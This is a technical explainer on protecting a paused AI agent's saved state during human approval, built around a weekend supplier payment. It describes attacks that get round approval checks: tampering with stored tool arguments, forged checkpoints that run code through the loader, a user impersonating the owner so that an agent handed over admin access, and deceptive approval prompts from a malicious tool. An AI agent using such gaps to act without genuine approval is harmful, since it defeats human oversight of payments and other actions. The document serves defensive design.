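# Keeping a Paused AI Agent's Saved State Trustworthy While It Waits for Human Approval

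## How an agent pauses for a person, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and ordinary software carries them out. At each step, the model either gives an answer or proposes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments, such as a request to send an email, delete rows or pay an account. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes this loop for the company's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The software calls the model, inspects the output, executes any tool calls and repeats these steps until the run reaches a stopping point.

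Some tool calls can do serious harm if they are wrong, so developers commonly make the agent stop and ask a person first. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time. The person may answer in a minute or after several days. Until then, the unfinished task sits in storage, where people and programs can alter it, and the facts that justified it may change.

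### From proposal to decision

*Human-in-the-loop*, from LangChain, the company behind the open-source agent framework LangGraph, describes a typical arrangement. Software between the model and the tools checks each proposed tool call against the developer's policy. A call that reads a table might run immediately. For a call that deletes rows, the software raises an interrupt, LangGraph saves the state of the run, and the application shows the call to a human reviewer for a decision.

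The reviewer can approve the call, edit its arguments, reject it with a reason, or respond in place of the tool. LangChain intends the last option for tools whose purpose is to ask the user a question, so the model receives the reviewer's words as a successful result, even if the reviewer typed "don't do this" to refuse the call.

The Agents SDK follows much the same pattern. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the SDK records an interruption instead of executing the tool and returns the pending calls with a resumable state. The application marks each call as approved or rejected and passes the state back in. This continues the old run instead of starting a new turn, so OpenAI's *Results and state* warns that the final answer of an interrupted run can be empty. A task interrupted in this way is a *paused run*. Its *saved state* is everything stored so that it can continue: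 messages, memory, plan, pending tool calls and position in the workflow. To *resume* is to continue the run from that state.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a design for business software in which the system stores the complete call as a snapshot and gives the agent a pending-approval identifier. The agent can then do other work until the decision comes back, so one risky operation doesn't block the whole session. However, the conversation may have moved on considerably by the time the approval arrives.

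### A payment that waits 64 hours

For example, an accounts agent at a mid-sized company proposes on Friday at 17:00 to pay a supplier's $4,800 invoice to the bank account listed in the company's supplier register. Policy requires a manager's approval, but the manager has gone home and doesn't approve the payment until Monday at 09:00, 64 hours later.

The simplest way for an agent to pause is to ask its question and wait, as Python's built-in `input` function does. LangChain's *Making it easier to build human-in-the-loop agents with interrupt* (2024) explains that this fails in production because `input` blocks the process and hardly works outside a command line or notebook. A process that waits over a weekend may also be stopped before anyone answers. According to Sattiraju's *Building AI Agents That Wait For Humans* (2026), Microsoft's cloud routinely shuts down idle functions, recycles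 containers, and replaces running code whenever someone deploys a new version.

Some platforms don't let a function keep running long enough to wait for a person. Amazon's Lambda service runs code on demand without a standing server, and its documentation limits an ordinary event function to 30 minutes per invocation. In September 2026, AWS (2026) introduced a 90-minute limit for certain functions on its managed instances. The manager's weekend is more than forty times as long as even that limit. For longer waits, Lambda lets the function stop and resume later. Under AWS's *Lambda durable functions*, a run can suspend for hours or days without compute charges and last up to a year in total, across as many invocations as it needs.

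So the software saves the run and lets the process end. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes an agent design that saves the conversation and takes a checkpoint of the workspace before any wait of unknown length, and only then announces the pause. If the system announced the pause first, a crash before the save could leave the manager approving a payment for a run that has no saved state.

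Somebody also has to decide what happens if no answer comes. LangGraph waits indefinitely by default. Microsoft's *Human interaction pattern* starts a timer when the wait begins and acts on whichever comes first, the person's answer or the deadline. Sattiraju's sample code sets that timer to 72 hours. The manager's approval would arrive with eight hours to spare, but if Monday were a public holiday, it would come too late.

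### Where the paused run lives

LangGraph keeps a paused agent's saved state in a database. A component called a checkpointer writes a *checkpoint*, a snapshot of that state at one moment, and a thread ID identifies which checkpoint to load. LangChain cautions that the current step, or node, restarts from its beginning rather than from the line where it stopped, so any code before the pause runs again. Other systems, including Lambda's durable functions, replay a recorded history of the run. CloudWeGo's *Eino Human-in-the-Loop Framework* describes a scheme similar to LangGraph's for agents written in Go. If two servers share one checkpoint store, either can resume a run the other paused.

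The OpenAI Agents SDK can convert a paused run's `RunState` object to JSON text, but leaves storage to the application. OpenAI's *휴먼인더루프 (HITL)*, the Korean edition of the SDK's guide to human approval, suggests keeping that text in a database or queue and rebuilding the object later, possibly in a different process. Apache Burr's *Human in the Loop* shows the equivalent for a web server, where each request loads the application, runs it once and returns.

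The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, permits a third arrangement in which the server stores nothing. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) recounts that, until July 2026, a server that needed an answer from the user kept the original call active while the client responded. The revised standard, announced in Model Context Protocol (2026), uses separate requests instead. The server replies that it needs input, and the client later repeats the call with the answers attached. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the server can put whatever context it needs into a token called `requestState`. The client returns this token unread, and the server must treat it as if an attacker had written it.

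The choice among the three largely determines who could alter the payment over the weekend. With a checkpoint, anyone who can write to the database could do so. With a serialized object, it depends on where the application's developers store the text. With a token, the client holds the saved state for the full 64 hours.

### Three failures over one weekend

Suppose someone with access to the store changes the account number in the saved payment on Saturday. The manager reads Friday's notification, which shows the right account, and approves. The agent resumes, loads the stored call and pays the wrong account. This attack, called *tampering*, succeeds when the software executes the saved arguments without comparing them with what the reviewer saw.

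Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software packages that execute agents, for this condition and could measure it in eight approval mechanisms. In four of these, including LangGraph's, someone other than the reviewer could change what ran after the approval without even writing to the store. Three blocked every change the auditors tried. One of those three, the OpenAI Agents SDK, ties each call's identifier to one exact set of arguments and rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ. The audit covers each runtime's documented default, and the auditors note that a careful team can close several of the gaps in its own code.

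Suppose that nobody touches the saved state, but on Saturday the supplier changes banks and enters its new details in the company's supplier portal. On Monday the agent resumes a payment to an account that the supplier has closed. This is *staleness*. The approval depended on a *premise*, a fact that has to hold for the decision to make sense, and the premise stopped holding while the run waited. Checks against tampering still pass, because the stored payment is the one the manager approved. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes more generally between a state that the system has saved and a state from which it should still continue. LangChain advises rereading prices, inventory and policy after a long pause, before the step that changes anything. The software can't simply substitute the new account number, because the manager approved a payment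 to the old one.

The third failure is *replay*, in which one approval triggers two payments. The manager clicks "approve", the page hangs, and the manager clicks again. Two server processes each load the same checkpoint, find an approval, and send $4,800. Khan (2026) tested this kind of race in *Resume Means Resume*. When several processes resumed one paused run at the same moment, the approved action ran once for every process in 36 of 40 test configurations. Two processes on separate machines duplicated the action in all ten trials. Resumes that arrived one after another did not duplicate it, so a test that clicks the button twice slowly will miss the fault. The missing property is *consume-once*, which means that at most one resume can use a given approval.

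Replay also has less obvious causes. If the process stops after the bank accepts the payment but before the agent records it, a retry can pay again, as LangChain warns. A *rollback*, which returns a run or its store to an earlier state, can erase the record that the approval was already used. In five of the mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues audited, a used approval worked again after a rollback.

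Staleness and replay can happen without an attacker, as they did with the supplier who changed banks and the manager with the slow web page. Unwanted changes to saved state can also be accidental. Khan found that LangGraph stored state that violated its own declared format and raised no error.

An agent can also fail to make an approved payment. In experiments for *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), the agent framework CrewAI recorded approvals correctly but did not always reschedule the approved step when it followed a paused branching or merging point in the workflow. It enforced all 672 rejections but omitted 336 of 672 approved actions. After a repair to the scheduling code, all 672 approved actions ran. A test that checked only for forbidden payments would have missed this fault.

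### Five terms

The remedies for these failures draw on a small vocabulary from cryptography and distributed systems.

A *digest* is a short fingerprint of data. SHA-256, the function that Kodathala and colleagues use, turns an input of any length into 256 bits, and changing one digit of the account number gives a completely different result. If the approval record (the stored decision on the payment) includes the payment's digest, the software can recompute the digest on Monday and compare it with the stored one. European payment rules apply a similar idea to people. The code that a payer enters must be linked to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the code.

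Computing a digest requires no secret, so whoever alters the payment can also replace the digest with a matching one. A *message authentication code* (MAC) prevents this by using a secret key. The software computes a tag t = MAC(k, m) from the key k and the saved state m, stores t beside m, and recomputes the tag on Monday to check that it matches. Without k, nobody can produce a matching tag for a changed payment. HMAC, the common kind of MAC, is built from an ordinary digest function. A valid tag shows that m came from someone who held the key and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that m is recent, because an old checkpoint still passes with its old tag.

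Both tools work on exact bytes, and software can write the same payment in several ways. If two programs put the amount and payee in a different order, or one writes 4800.00 and the other 4800, their digests differ even though the payment is the same. A *canonical form* is one agreed way of writing an action, so that two actions have the same digest exactly when they are the same action. The digest of an action a is then h = H(C(a)), where C writes a in canonical form and H is the digest function. RFC 8785 is a published standard for canonical JSON. Kodathala and colleagues found that an approval toolkit from Microsoft wrote decimal numbers in Python's own style rather than the standard's, so three of five sample values would have given a different digest in a checker written in another language. This mismatch blocks a legitimate action rather than letting a false one through, which is the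 safer error.

A *nonce* is a value used only once, typically a long random number. Suppose the supplier sends two invoices for $4,800 in one month, and the payment call contains only the payee, account and amount. The two calls have the same digest, so an approval of one would also be valid for the other. A fresh nonce in each approval makes the two approvals distinct. It prevents reuse only if the software keeps a durable list of accepted nonces where rolling back the run does not erase it.

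An *idempotency key* helps when the agent has sent a payment request and does not know whether it arrived. The key is an identifier attached to the request, and the bank carries out requests with the same key only once. The key must stay the same across retries. If the program generates a new key each time it restarts, the bank will treat a retry as a second payment. The bank must also support such keys, and not every service does.

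### Who or what can interfere

The *client* is the browser, chat application or partner's program through which answers come back. Some clients can call the resume interface directly, and under MCP the client may carry the state itself. Kodathala and colleagues examine what callers other than the reviewer can change through the resume interface; they do not count the reviewer's own edits as a fault. In all three releases of the Agno framework they tried, including the latest, a remote caller could replace the approved arguments. A client may also pose as the reviewer. The same paper recounts a case from a two-week red-team study, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Someone took the owner's display name in a chat service, and the agent, which had no better evidence of identity, deleted its own memory and handed over administrative access.

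*Someone with access to the store* might be a database administrator, or an attacker with the password of a service account that several applications share. Protections against clients do not necessarily stop such a person. Google's Agent Development Kit rejected all five mismatched confirmations that the auditors sent through its normal interface, but someone who could write to the session database could still substitute arguments.

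A *malicious tool or service* can affect the saved state even without access to the database, because its output enters the conversation, which is saved and read again by the model after the resume. It may also control the text that the reviewer sees. Using MCP's form-style questions, Kodathala and colleagues had a server produce identical requests for two payments to different accounts, one of 10 and one of 10,000. Both went through once the user accepted. An agent under hostile influence can also wear a reviewer down with requests. The auditors could measure this in seven mechanisms, and none of them limited requests within a run.

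An *insider* is someone who already has legitimate rights, such as the engineer who deploys the code, the operator who holds the MAC key, or the manager. A MAC does not protect against someone who holds its key, which is one reason to have the reviewer sign the approval with a key on a separate device. Protecting saved state cannot stop a manager from knowingly approving a false invoice, and Kodathala and colleagues place that case outside their threat model.

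*Ordinary crashes* also belong on the list because, although unintended, they can have the same effects on a payment. When Khan killed a LangGraph process, the framework recovered but repeated work it had already durably recorded as done. CrewAI also repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation, and one version of pydantic-graph could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step.

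## Choosing what to save and how the run restarts

When the manager approves the supplier's payment on Monday, a new process must return to the point where Friday's process stopped. It can either load a checkpoint and continue from there, or rerun the workflow's code from the beginning and take the results of finished steps from a record. This choice determines which values the software has to save and how easily a code change over the weekend can break the paused run.

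### Loading a checkpoint

LangChain describes a LangGraph run as a series of super-steps, each of which executes one or more nodes. LangGraph saves a snapshot at the end of every super-step, and a run can resume only from one of these snapshots.

Suppose the accounts agent has three nodes. The first reads the invoice, the second calls the model to decide what to do, and the third asks the manager for approval and then pays. On Monday LangGraph loads the snapshot from just before the third node and runs that node from its first line, so the model doesn't run again. But if the developer had put the model call and the approval request in the same node, resuming would call the model a second time. That call might return a different payment, and the code would apply Friday's approval to it.

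The developer also chooses how often LangGraph writes to storage. In the "exit" mode that LangChain describes, it saves only when the graph finishes, fails or pauses to ask a person a question. In "async" mode it saves while the next step is running, and in "sync" mode it saves before the next step starts. The "exit" mode does save the pause, but after the approval it saves nothing more until the graph stops again. If the process crashes on Monday after paying but before the graph finishes, the newest checkpoint is still Friday's, and a restart may pay again.

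### Replaying an event history

An *event history* is an append-only list of what a run has done, from which software can rebuild the run's state. Azure Durable Functions, Microsoft's service for long-running workflows, uses one. According to Microsoft's *Durable orchestrations*, the framework records the workflow's actions rather than storing its current state directly, and it reruns the workflow function from the start each time there is new work. When the code calls a function that the history lists as finished, the framework returns the recorded result instead of calling the function again. By the end of the history, the local variables have their old values and the code can go on to new work.

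Temporal, another widely used workflow system, separates the code that decides what happens next (the workflow) from the functions that do the outside work (activities). Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* follows a pizza order during which the worker, the process running the code, crashes. After a timeout, ten seconds by default, the Temporal service schedules the work again. A worker then fetches the event history and reruns the workflow with the original input. The code issues the same commands as before, such as measuring the distance to the customer, but the worker matches them against recorded events instead of carrying them out. Once the recorded events run out, the worker issues commands for real.

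For the supplier's payment, the history would contain the text of the invoice, the model's proposal and the notice to the manager, and the manager's answer would arrive as another event. The developer still has to choose a deadline. The sample approval code in Temporal's *AI Engineering Patterns* cancels after 24 hours, so it would have cancelled this payment on Saturday at 17:00, 40 hours before the manager came back.

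The history of an agent with many steps also grows, so Temporal suggests starting a fresh execution when it approaches about 10,000 events or 10 MB. The old execution passes its current state to the new one, and that state is in effect a checkpoint. To keep it small, Temporal recommends carrying over only a fixed window of messages, such as the last 20. The older messages remain in the earlier record, but the model no longer sees them. If the reason for a payment appears only in an early message, the developer should save it as a separate field.

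### Values that can differ the second time

Replay works only if the code takes the same path each time. Temporal calls a workflow deterministic if the same input always produces the same commands in the same order. In its walkthrough, a nondeterministic reporting workflow draws a random number and sleeps for four hours if the number is at least 50. The first execution draws 84, so the history records a timer. The replay draws 14, skips the timer and goes straight to writing the report. That command doesn't match the timer in the history, so the replay can't continue.

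Clock readings cause the same problem. If the accounts workflow asks for approval only when someone proposes a payment after 16:00, the code may take the approval branch on Friday at 17:00, then read the clock again when it replays on Monday at 09:00 and take the other branch. Microsoft's *Orchestrator function code constraints* therefore tells developers to use the framework's own clock, which returns the same time at every replay. The framework also has a replay-safe generator for identifiers. A random number should come from an activity, whose result the framework saves in the history, or from a generator with a fixed seed. Microsoft also warns against reading environment variables inside the workflow, since an operator may change them during the wait. The workflow should receive such settings as input or from an activity. Network calls should also go in activities.

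A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and Temporal lists model calls as non-deterministic. Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration* runs each model call as an activity, so replay doesn't repeat it. This is especially useful when a person has to approve the result, because on Monday the workflow still has the payment the model proposed on Friday, rather than a new proposal the manager has never seen.

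A checkpoint system needs less of this discipline because it doesn't rerun finished steps. However, LangGraph also has a Functional API, in which the developer writes the workflow as an ordinary function, and this function does replay. LangChain explains that LangGraph matches saved results and people's answers to calls by their position in the replay. If a developer adds or removes a call before the pause, a saved value can go to the wrong call. A change on Saturday could therefore make the manager's "approve" the answer to a different question. Temporal stops the workflow at a mismatch, which is inconvenient but safer than continuing with a misplaced approval.

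For a short workflow with one approval, a checkpoint is usually enough if the model call and the approval are in separate nodes. An event history suits runs with many calls to outside services, because after a crash the run can continue from the last recorded result. However, developers have to keep the workflow code deterministic for as long as any run is waiting.

### What each kind of checkpoint leaves out

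The *recovery boundary* separates what a checkpoint restores from what it leaves as it is. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 agent systems and sorted their checkpoints by whether they restore the framework's own state, the agent's workspace or the whole machine.

LangGraph saves the framework's state, which includes messages, intermediate results and pending steps. It doesn't save files the agent has written or programs it has started. Its checkpointers save one thread, while separate stores hold long-term facts and preferences that many threads share. If another run changes the supplier's entry in a store on Sunday, the payment run will read the new entry on Monday along with its old messages.

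Cline, a coding agent that works inside a programmer's editor, copies the project's files into a separate Git repository after it changes a file or runs a terminal command. It links each copy to a position in the task history. The copy leaves out installed software, active services, the memory of running programs and any file outside the project. The user can restore the files, the task history or both, and restoring only one may combine a conversation from one moment with files from another.

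E2B runs agents' programs in isolated cloud computers called sandboxes, and a snapshot saves a sandbox's files and memory, including running processes. The snapshot doesn't include anything outside the sandbox, such as the conversation if the agent framework runs elsewhere. An application can start several sandboxes from one snapshot, so the same paused run could continue in two places.

An event history can't restore everything either. Replay rebuilds the workflow's variables but doesn't rerun finished activities. If an activity saved the invoice as a PDF on the first worker's disk and a different worker resumed the run on Monday, the second worker would get the file's path from the history but find no file there.

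Even a snapshot of the whole machine doesn't include the bank or the company's supplier register.

### When correctly restored parts do not fit together

Wu and colleagues describe a restored run as a mixture of states from different times. In slightly simplified notation, the run continues from

X = (S_K(t_c), ρ, W(t_r)).

Here K is the set of components that the checkpoint covers, and S_K(t_c) is their state at time t_c, when the software created the checkpoint. ρ is the state of the components inside the agent system that the checkpoint doesn't cover. Some of these may be newer than the checkpoint because they kept running, and others may be older because they restarted. W(t_r) is the outside world at the time of recovery, t_r.

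For the payment, X might consist of Friday's tool call, a working folder that the server rebuilt from a template on Monday, and Monday's supplier register. The software may have restored its part perfectly, yet this combination could never have occurred in an uninterrupted run. Wu and colleagues use the term *execution continuity* for the requirement that the states, decisions and effects carried across a recovery fit together as they would in such a run. They define five ways in which a restored run can break it:

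- *Incomplete internal state coverage* means that the checkpoint omits internal state that the run still needs. For example, the saved state marks a deployment file as checked, but after a crash the server has put back the unchecked original.
- *Inconsistent checkpoint state* means that the restored parts come from moments that don't fit together. For example, the conversation records that the tests passed, but the restored code dates from before the fix that the tests covered.
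- *External state mismatch* means that the saved state relies on an outside fact that has changed. For example, a restored mailing list for confidential documents still includes an employee who has left.
- *Unbound nondeterministic replay* means that a repeated step gives a different result, and nothing ties the new result to what the run had established before. For example, a random selection of tests finds a defect, the process crashes before saving this, and the next selection misses the defect.
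- *Unrecorded external effects* means that an action has changed the outside world but the restored state has no record of it. For example, an agent creates a cloud credential, crashes and creates another, so the first stays active with nobody tracking it.

Because inconsistent state is easy to confuse with missing state, the paper defines a checkpoint as consistent if, for every event it reflects, it also reflects the earlier events in the saved components that caused it. The checkpoint in the test example is inconsistent because it includes the test result but not the fix that led to it. The paper defines an external mismatch using a function Γ(s, W), which equals 1 if the assumptions in the saved state s hold in the outside world W, and 0 otherwise. A mismatch occurs when the assumptions hold at time t_c but not at time t_r, so that Γ(s, W(t_c)) = 1 but Γ(s, W(t_r)) = 0. A stale premise,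 such as the supplier's closed account, is one such mismatch.

To measure how often these conditions occur, Wu and colleagues used 347 traces from two benchmarks. The 241 traces from TerminalBench cover command-line work, and the 106 from AgentBench cover shell commands, databases and a simulated household. They tested five systems on each trace, for a total of 1,735 framework-task runs. Besides LangGraph, Cline and E2B, the systems were CrewAI, which saves framework state, and Hermes, a general-purpose agent that saves workspace files. In each run, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own mechanism and examined what followed. The table gives the percentage of each system's 347 runs in which each condition occurred.

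| System | Incomplete coverage | Inconsistent state | External mismatch | Different replay | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LangGraph | 86.5 | 0 | 28.5 | 65.7 | 4.9 |
| CrewAI | 94.5 | 0 | 0 | 79.5 | 2.0 |
| Hermes | 73.2 | 69.2 | 12.7 | 63.4 | 3.2 |
| Cline | 81.8 | 71.8 | 0 | 79.3 | 1.2 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 15.9 | 50.4 | 0.3 |
| All five | 67.2 | 28.2 | 11.4 | 67.7 | 2.3 |

The recovery boundary explains much of this pattern. LangGraph and CrewAI save their own state at a common point, so it is consistent, but they don't save files. Hermes and Cline save files, but can restore them to a different moment from the conversation. E2B captures files and memory together, which removed both internal problems in these tests. It didn't address changes in the outside world, and half of its runs still behaved differently when the agent repeated its steps.

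Wu and colleagues caution against reading the figures as a security ranking, because the systems create checkpoints at different times. They attribute CrewAI's figure of zero for external mismatches to a checkpoint created before the run depended on anything external. The low figures for unrecorded effects also reflect the choice of tasks, since few of them changed anything in an external service, while an agent that pays invoices does so all the time.

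The large percentages are not rates of successful attack either, because the study counted a state as security-relevant if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome, which includes many ordinary errors. Still, when the researchers sampled 30 of the confirmed failures and built an attack on each, all 30 attacks worked. In three fuller demonstrations, Hermes released a repository containing malware as verified, Cline forwarded mail from the wrong mailbox, and a LangGraph workflow paid twice on one approval.

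A paused run is usually in a better position than the runs in this study because it normally resumes from its latest checkpoint. The study's runs went back to a random checkpoint and repeated the work after it. But during a 64-hour wait, a paused run can still lose its working folder, or the supplier register can change, so incomplete coverage and external mismatch apply to it directly.

### When the code changes during the wait

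The software is often updated during a wait of several days. LangChain explains that LangGraph immediately applies the latest code to every run, including paused ones, so a bug fix from Saturday reaches the payment on Monday. But the new code has to work with the old checkpoint. If a developer has renamed or removed the node where the run paused, LangGraph can't find the place to restart and the run fails. Renaming a saved field, or adding a required field without a default value, can also break the run. LangChain recommends adding the new node or field alongside the old one and removing the old one only when no waiting run depends on it.

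Code that loads without an error can still apply the wrong rules. Suppose the company adds a fraud check before the payment node on Saturday. The paused run restarts at the payment node, so it never reaches the check. LangChain generally advises saving a version number at the start of each run and using it to choose the run's path. In its example, old runs deliberately skip a new policy check and finish under the rules they started with. That may be right for a change in customer service, but the company probably wants old runs to go through a new fraud check. It would have to send them back through the check or cancel them and ask for approval again.

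Replay is stricter about code changes, because the new code has to reproduce the old history. In one Microsoft example, a function that used to return true or false now returns text, and the new code fails when it tries to read the true-or-false value in an earlier run's history as text. In another example, a developer inserts a notification between two existing calls. The replay reaches the notification where the history contains the next call, and the framework raises an error. Some runs affected by such changes stay "Running" indefinitely. Temporal treats a mismatch as a temporary fault by default and keeps retrying, so the supplier's payment would neither go out nor fail until someone repaired the code.

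Temporal's *Worker Versioning* gives developers two ways to avoid this. A pinned workflow finishes on the version of the code that started it, so developers have to keep old workers running beside new ones. An auto-upgrade workflow moves to the new version, and developers have to patch the code so that it can still follow old histories. For AI agents that run for weeks, Temporal recommends pinning and moving to the new version whenever the agent starts a fresh execution. Azure similarly attaches a permanent version to each run when it starts, and the code can branch on that version. Developers can also deploy the old and new code side by side with separate storage.

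A run pinned to the code version it started on also keeps that version's bugs. If a payment run starts on Friday and Saturday's release corrects the way the agent checks payees, the pinned run still uses the faulty check. A team that pins its workflows therefore needs a way to cancel waiting runs or move them to the new version when it fixes a security flaw.

The format of the saved state needs its own version. OpenAI advises developers to store a version marker for the agent definitions or the SDK with the serialized run if approvals may take a while, so that the application can load the run with matching code. The SDK's JavaScript edition also writes a schema version into the saved state, but that number describes only the SDK's format and doesn't change when a developer edits a prompt or a tool. Sometimes a small conversion is enough to make old state work with new code. LangChain's *Managing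 State Schema Changes Across LangSmith Deployment Versions* gives an example in which old checkpoints hold a due date as a list of numbers, and the new code converts the list to a date when loading the state.

A changed tool can be harder to notice. Suppose the payment tool took amounts in dollars on Friday but switched to cents on Saturday. The saved amount, 4800, still passes every type check, but it now means $48. If the software saved the tool's version with the call, it can detect the change and stop. As with the supplier's new account number, it shouldn't correct the amount silently.

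Models and prompts can also change during the wait. Temporal's statement that a new prompt inside an activity doesn't affect workflows in progress is true only of model calls already in the history. A call first made on Monday uses whatever prompt its worker has by then, and pinning the company's code doesn't prevent a model provider from changing or withdrawing a model. The approved payment should therefore go from the saved state to the payment tool without another model call. The model can write the email to the supplier afterwards, since a change in the email's wording does less harm.

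### Listing what a run must save

To decide what to save, a developer can start with the steps that have not yet run. For each step after the checkpoint, the developer can list the internal state that the step reads, then check that the checkpoint contains this state or that the run rebuilds it before the step needs it. Any state that is neither saved nor rebuilt in time is a gap in the checkpoint's coverage. Wu and colleagues built software that applies this rule to find such gaps.

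After Monday's approval, the accounts agent has to pay the supplier, attach the invoice to the accounting entry and send a confirmation. Applied to these steps, the rule gives roughly this list, with outside facts and version numbers added:

| What the remaining steps need | Where it is on Friday | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| Payee, account, amount and invoice number | Pending tool call | The exact values and the tool's version |
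| Invoice PDF | Agent's working folder | A copy in durable storage, with its location and digest |
| Messages and plan | Framework state, sometimes also a session store | Both, from the same moment |
| Model's proposal, times and generated identifiers | Memory of the running process | The values themselves, for reuse after the restart |
| Workflow code, state format, prompt and model | Deployed software | A version identifier for each |
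| Supplier's bank details | Company's supplier register | The value that the agent read and when, so that the software can check it again |
| Access to the bank's payment service | Secret store | A reference to the credential, never the credential itself |

The session store is on the list because OpenAI's SDK can keep the conversation separately from the `RunState` object. The application then has to supply the same store when it resumes the run. A serialized run includes the application's context, so credentials can enter the saved state by accident. OpenAI advises developers to keep secrets out of the context. Replacing the context when the run loads doesn't remove a secret from the copy already in storage.

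File size limits can also leave gaps in a checkpoint. Hermes, for example, skips any file larger than 10 MB, so it could miss a long scanned invoice even though the working folder is inside the recovery boundary.

The saved plan should also avoid wording whose meaning can change while the agent waits. In their runs, Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 expressions whose meaning depended on the circumstances, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. If the agent writes "pay by tomorrow" on Friday and rereads it on Monday, the deadline shifts from Saturday to Tuesday. The plan should give the date and identify the invoice by its number rather than as "the latest one".

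Wu and colleagues also found that repeated runs diverged more when the saved state did not specify the next step, the test for success or details of the environment. For example, an agent can continue in many more ways from "deal with the invoice" than from "pay invoice 1182, confirm that the bank returned a receipt, then email the supplier."

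## Protecting the saved state from tampering

On Monday the accounts agent reads back the bytes it stored on Friday. A message authentication code (MAC) can reveal whether someone has changed the account number in them. But the software also has to turn the bytes back into messages, dates and tool calls. If it does this carelessly, someone who changed the bytes may be able to run their own code on the agent's server.

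### Loading a checkpoint can run code

Software saves objects by serializing them (writing them out as bytes) and loads them by deserializing those bytes. Some formats hold only plain data such as text and numbers. Others also name the kind of object to rebuild, and the loader calls the code that matches that name. Unless the loader restricts the names it accepts, whoever wrote the bytes can choose which code it calls.

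LangGraph's default serializer has had this flaw more than once. OSV's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes the first case. The serializer normally used a binary format called msgpack but switched to a "json" mode for data containing certain illegal Unicode characters. Loading data saved in that mode could run arbitrary code. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langgraph-Checkpoint package*, an attacker didn't need database access, only a way to get the application to save a payload in this mode. An agent that reads invoices and emails regularly saves text written by outsiders. OSV rates the flaw 7.4 out of 10 and lists version 3.0.0 of the checkpoint library as the fix. According to Docker's *CVE-2025-64439*, the loader in that version rebuilds only types on an approved list, and LangGraph deprecated saving in "json" mode.

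OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) describes another flaw involving JSON checkpoints. This one has a stricter precondition, because the attacker must be able to change checkpoint bytes in the store. Its severity score is 6.8 on an older version of the scoring system, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Version 4.1.1 fixes the flaw. According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in TuxCare's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026), the loader now rebuilds objects only through their default constructors. As a side effect, some checkpoints from before October 2025 now load as plain dictionaries instead of the objects the application expects.

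A related flaw in the msgpack format, CVE-2026-28277, has the same precondition. Even after the fix, the loader still rebuilds unlisted types by default and only logs a warning, according to GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026). Developers have to turn on a strict mode to block these types, and even then a checkpointer that doesn't support the approved list may not apply it.

LangGraph's maintainers describe both 2026 flaws as defence-in-depth issues. They argue that in most deployments, unauthorized write access to the checkpoint store "already implies a serious incident", and they knew of no attacks in practice. They are partly right, because someone with that access can change the account number in the supplier's payment without exploiting the loader. Restricting who can write to the store should therefore come first.

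An attacker gains more by controlling the agent's process than by controlling its database, because the process can use the company's credential for the bank and holds the MAC key. If the loader runs an attacker's code before the software checks the MAC, the attacker can take the key and produce valid tags for any other saved state.

The argument also assumes that forged bytes can reach the loader only through a write to the store, which isn't always true. The security company Check Point found a flaw in how LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer built database queries. A user's search filter could add an invented checkpoint to the query results without writing to the store, and LangGraph would load it like a real one. The attack worked only in self-hosted applications that let users control the filter on a run's history. The Redis checkpointer had a similar query flaw.

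According to *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), LangChain received the report on 19 November 2025, fixed the SQLite query on 10 December and fixed the msgpack flaw on 5 March 2026. The December update had already closed this route when the maintainers wrote in March that they knew of no practical one, but installations without that update were still exposed. Porat also wrote on 11 June that LangGraph's JSON loading did not lead to code execution. CVE-2026-48775, published five days later, concerns code execution through JSON loading. It is safer to verify the MAC before passing the bytes to a loader than to rely on anyone's judgement of that loader.

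### When the client holds the state

Under MCP's `requestState` arrangement, the client keeps the saved state between requests, so every client has write access to it by design. Körbächer gives the example of a token that records three files to delete and a step at which the user must confirm. If the server doesn't protect the token, a client can change the step and the file list, and the server will continue as though the user had agreed. Encoding the token in base64 doesn't help, because anyone can decode it, edit it and encode it again.

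The revision of 28 July 2026 therefore sets rules for servers. If the returned state influences authorization, access to resources or business logic, Model Context Protocol requires the server to protect its integrity, for example with an HMAC, and to reject any state that fails the check. A server may leave out this protection only if tampering could cause nothing worse than a failed request. The standard also recommends, without strictly requiring it, that the protected part contain three things for the server to check on return:

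- the *principal*, meaning the authenticated identity that the state belongs to, so that another user can't present it;
- a short expiry time, so that the state doesn't remain usable after its circumstances have changed;
- an identifier for the original request, such as the method name and a digest of the important parameters, so that a client can't attach the state from one payment to a request for another.

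Even with these measures, a client can use the same saved state more than once. The server checks only the token, the request, the caller's identity and the time, so if a client sends a valid token and request twice before the token expires, both pass. The server can't prevent this by recording the first use inside the token, because the client may have kept an earlier copy. *ACRFence* (2026), a study of agents restored from checkpoints, notes that a service that checks only a token's signature will accept a used token again. The standard therefore tells servers to enforce single use themselves, which requires a record on the server.

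The official Python toolkit for MCP applies most of these rules automatically, but its defaults suit short waits. According to Model Context Protocol's *request_state*, the toolkit encrypts and authenticates each token with a key that it generates when the process starts, and the token expires after 600 seconds. The manager's weekend lasts 230,400 seconds, so the payment's token would expire on Friday at 17:10, and a restart before then would make it unreadable. A team with long waits has to supply a shared key and a longer expiry. Model Context Protocol notes that the most common cause of rejection is a retry that reaches a process with a different key, rather than an attack.

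The check on the principal also depends on the setup. If the login service identifies only the client software and not the user, everyone who uses that software may count as the same principal. If a proxy handles logins before requests reach the toolkit, the toolkit has no principal to check unless the developer supplies one. Even a correct check shows only who returned the state, not that the manager approved the payment.

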